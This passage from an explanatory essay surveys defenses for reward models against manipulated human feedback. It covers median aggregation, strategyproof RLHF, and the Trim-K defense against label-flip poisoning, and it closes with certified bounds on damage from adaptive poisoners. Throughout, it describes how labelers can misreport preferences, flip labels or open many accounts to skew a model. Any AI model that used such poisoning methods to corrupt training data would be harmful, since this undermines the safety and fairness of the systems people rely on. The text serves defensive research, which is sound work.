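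The median also ignores honest people with strong minority preferences. If seven people have a weight of 1 and three have −3, the mean is −0.2 but the median is 1, the same as it would be without the three. Jiang and colleagues point out that the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each parameter separately, assumes that honest participants' updates are similar. If parameters are shared and only 5% of accounts have voted on medical questions, the other 95% may have no effect on a parameter that matters only for medicine, so the median update to that parameter would be zero. The model would learn nothing from honest medical votes either. Taking the median only among people who voted on the subject would fix this, but an attacker would need far fewer accounts to outnumber the honest voters.

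### When honest voting is the best strategy

A learning method is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences, whatever other people report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences, Pessimistic Social Welfare and MaxMin-RLHF, are not strategyproof.

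In the paper's example for the first method, answer A scores 0.5 on each of two features, and answer B scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. One labeler cares only about the first feature and the other only about the second. A gives them a total of 1.0 and B gives 0.75, so the system chooses A. But if the first labeler pretends to dislike the second feature, A's reported total falls to 0.5 and the system chooses B. The lie raises the first labeler's score from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the second's from 0.5 to 0.

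A single labeler can do much more damage than this. In a numerical version of their proof, ten honest labelers each get a value of almost 1 from answer A and nothing from B. An eleventh gets 0.01 from B and nothing from A. B also scores highly on a feature that nobody cares about, and the eleventh labeler claims to care about it ten times as much as each honest labeler cares about A. B's reported total is now very slightly higher than A's, so the system chooses B, and the true total falls from about 10 to 0.01. Changing the numbers can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

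This worst case requires a lot of data. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons from each labeler. When labelers vote, they can exaggerate a preference only by voting more consistently. A reward difference of 10 implies one contrary vote in about 22,000, so twenty votes can't establish a preference that strong.

With k labelers, any strategyproof method, meaning one in which no labeler can ever gain by lying, achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare in the worst case. The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a result about elections from the 1970s. If a voting rule can produce three or more different winners and no voter can ever gain by voting dishonestly, one voter must be a dictator whose favorite always wins.

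To apply it, Kleine Buening and colleagues turn an election into a problem of learning from preferences. Each candidate becomes an answer, and each labeler gets a value of 1 from their favorite, almost 1 from their second choice and almost 0 from the rest. Suppose there are eleven labelers, the dictator's favorite is everyone else's last choice, and the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favorite. The dictator's favorite then produces a total welfare of about 1, while the second choice would produce almost 11.

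Choosing the dictator at random doesn't help. If each of the eleven has a different favorite but they all share a second choice, a random dictator never picks the shared choice, and the total is again about 1 instead of 11. A strategyproof rule can also choose between only two fixed answers, but it does badly when nobody likes either.

The theorem applies because all users share the same policy. If each person's answers depended only on that person's votes, everyone could be the dictator of their own answers without harming anyone else. For a personalized reward model, the theorem therefore applies only to the parts that users share, such as basis rewards, an encoder or common starting weights.

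Kleine Buening and colleagues get around the limit by accepting a small incentive to lie and making further assumptions. Their method estimates each labeler's reward weights separately, with a margin of uncertainty around them. It then takes the median for each feature and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result within that uncertainty. The most a labeler can gain by lying is proportional to

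κ × √(d / n),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeler, and κ is smaller when those comparisons give good information about every policy the system might choose. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain.

The proof assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that the policy can vary each feature independently. Users then in effect vote separately on whether to have more or less of each feature, and someone who already wants more gains nothing by exaggerating. The features of real answers can't always vary independently, since an answer can't be both very short and very detailed.

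The possible loss of welfare includes a term proportional to k × √(d / n). With 5,000 labelers (k), 20 comparisons each (n) and 10 features (d), this term is about 3,500, so the guarantee has no practical use with so little data per person. Kleine Buening and colleagues also conclude that the method approaches the best policy as more labelers join, because the median approaches the mean. But in the example with weights of 1 and −3, the median and mean have opposite signs, and adding more people in the same proportions wouldn't bring them closer.

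Strategyproofness also doesn't guarantee security, because someone who really wants harmful answers can report that truthfully. It concerns one labeler's choice of what to report, so it doesn't stop a person from opening ten accounts and getting ten votes.

### Removing the comparisons that could do the most damage

A company can limit the comparisons whose labels would matter most if they were false, instead of limiting accounts. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, build this defense on their earlier finding that flipping a label in a log-linear model has a fixed effect, equal in size to β times the distance between the two answers' features. The size is the same whichever answer the user chose, so the company can calculate it without trusting the label.

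Their Trim-K method removes the K comparisons with the largest effects before training. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives them less weight. If the attacker flips at most K of N votes, the flips that survive trimming can shift the training direction by no more than

K × δ / (N − K),

where δ is the largest effect among the remaining comparisons. Trimming also introduces an error of its own, because it removes honest votes. To extend the guarantee from single training steps to the final model, Yang and colleagues assume that the model's parameters stay within a limited region during training. K also has to be at least as large as the true number of flips.

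The test used 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a public data set, with 30% of the labels flipped. It measured how far each model was from one trained on clean data.

| Attack | Without trimming | Trim-K | Soft-Trim-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips the comparisons with the largest effects | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Aims for a chosen target model | 0.1296 | 0.1176 | 0.1232 |

In the second row, all three versions include a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. The first attack is the ideal case for Trim-K, which removes exactly the comparisons that the attacker flipped. Against the second attack, trimming reduced the deviation by only 9%.

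Yang and colleagues call the 30% attack a severe stress test. Across three data sets, the versions with the penalty beat ordinary training when 20% to 30% of the labels were flipped. With smaller attacks, however, the defense could do more harm than the attack.

Trim-K doesn't penalize people for voting against the majority. But the comparisons it removes, those between very different answers, may include many between a clearly safe answer and a clearly dangerous one. Those comparisons hold the honest votes that best protect the safety margin, and removing them would lose those votes. Trim-K could also remove much of the evidence about a rare taste that shows only when answers differ a lot. A company could exempt safety comparisons that trusted people have checked.

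### Certifying what remains

A certificate is a proven upper limit on the damage from any attack that meets certain assumptions, whereas a test only shows how much damage the tested attacks do. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates such limits for models that learn continuously, against an attacker who can watch the model and choose each false data point accordingly.

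They assume that each new data point has a fixed probability ε of being fake and that the attacker must choose fake values from a limited range. Both assumptions matter even for a simple running average. If honest values average 1, 5% of the data is fake and fake values can't go below −1, an attacker can pull the long-run average as low as 0.90. If fake values can go down to −10, the average can fall to 0.45.

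For more complicated models, Bose and colleagues give every possible state of the model, θ, a number λ(θ). The attacker's long-run average damage can't exceed the largest possible value of

damage(θ) + expected λ(next state) − λ(θ).

Over many steps, each step's λ cancels against the next one's, leaving only the damage. Any choice of λ gives a valid limit, so they search for one that makes the limit as low as possible. They then choose the learning rate and the penalty on large parameters by minimizing

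loss on clean data + κ × certified damage,

where κ here sets how much the company values robustness.

They tested certificates for poisoning rates of 1% to 5% on image classification, where the damage from three kinds of attack always stayed below the certified limit. They also trained a simple reward model on HelpSteer, a data set of answers that people scored for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The reward was a weighted sum of features from BERT, an older language model. Poor choices of learning rate and penalty made this reward model much more vulnerable, according to both the certificates and the attacks.

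Of these defenses, this one comes closest to certified protection for a reward model, but it covers only linear models, and the model tested treated all users alike. It could suit a design that freezes its network and learns a few shared weights, but not one that retrains the whole network. The settings that give better certificates may also make the model slower to learn from new users or to learn rare preferences.

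The certificate limits average damage over whatever data the company chooses as the target, so the company could calculate separate certificates for dangerous prompts or for a particular group of users. But the assumed poisoning rate would have to be right for the votes that affect those prompts or users, and the share of false votes on one dangerous subject can be far higher than in the data as a whole.
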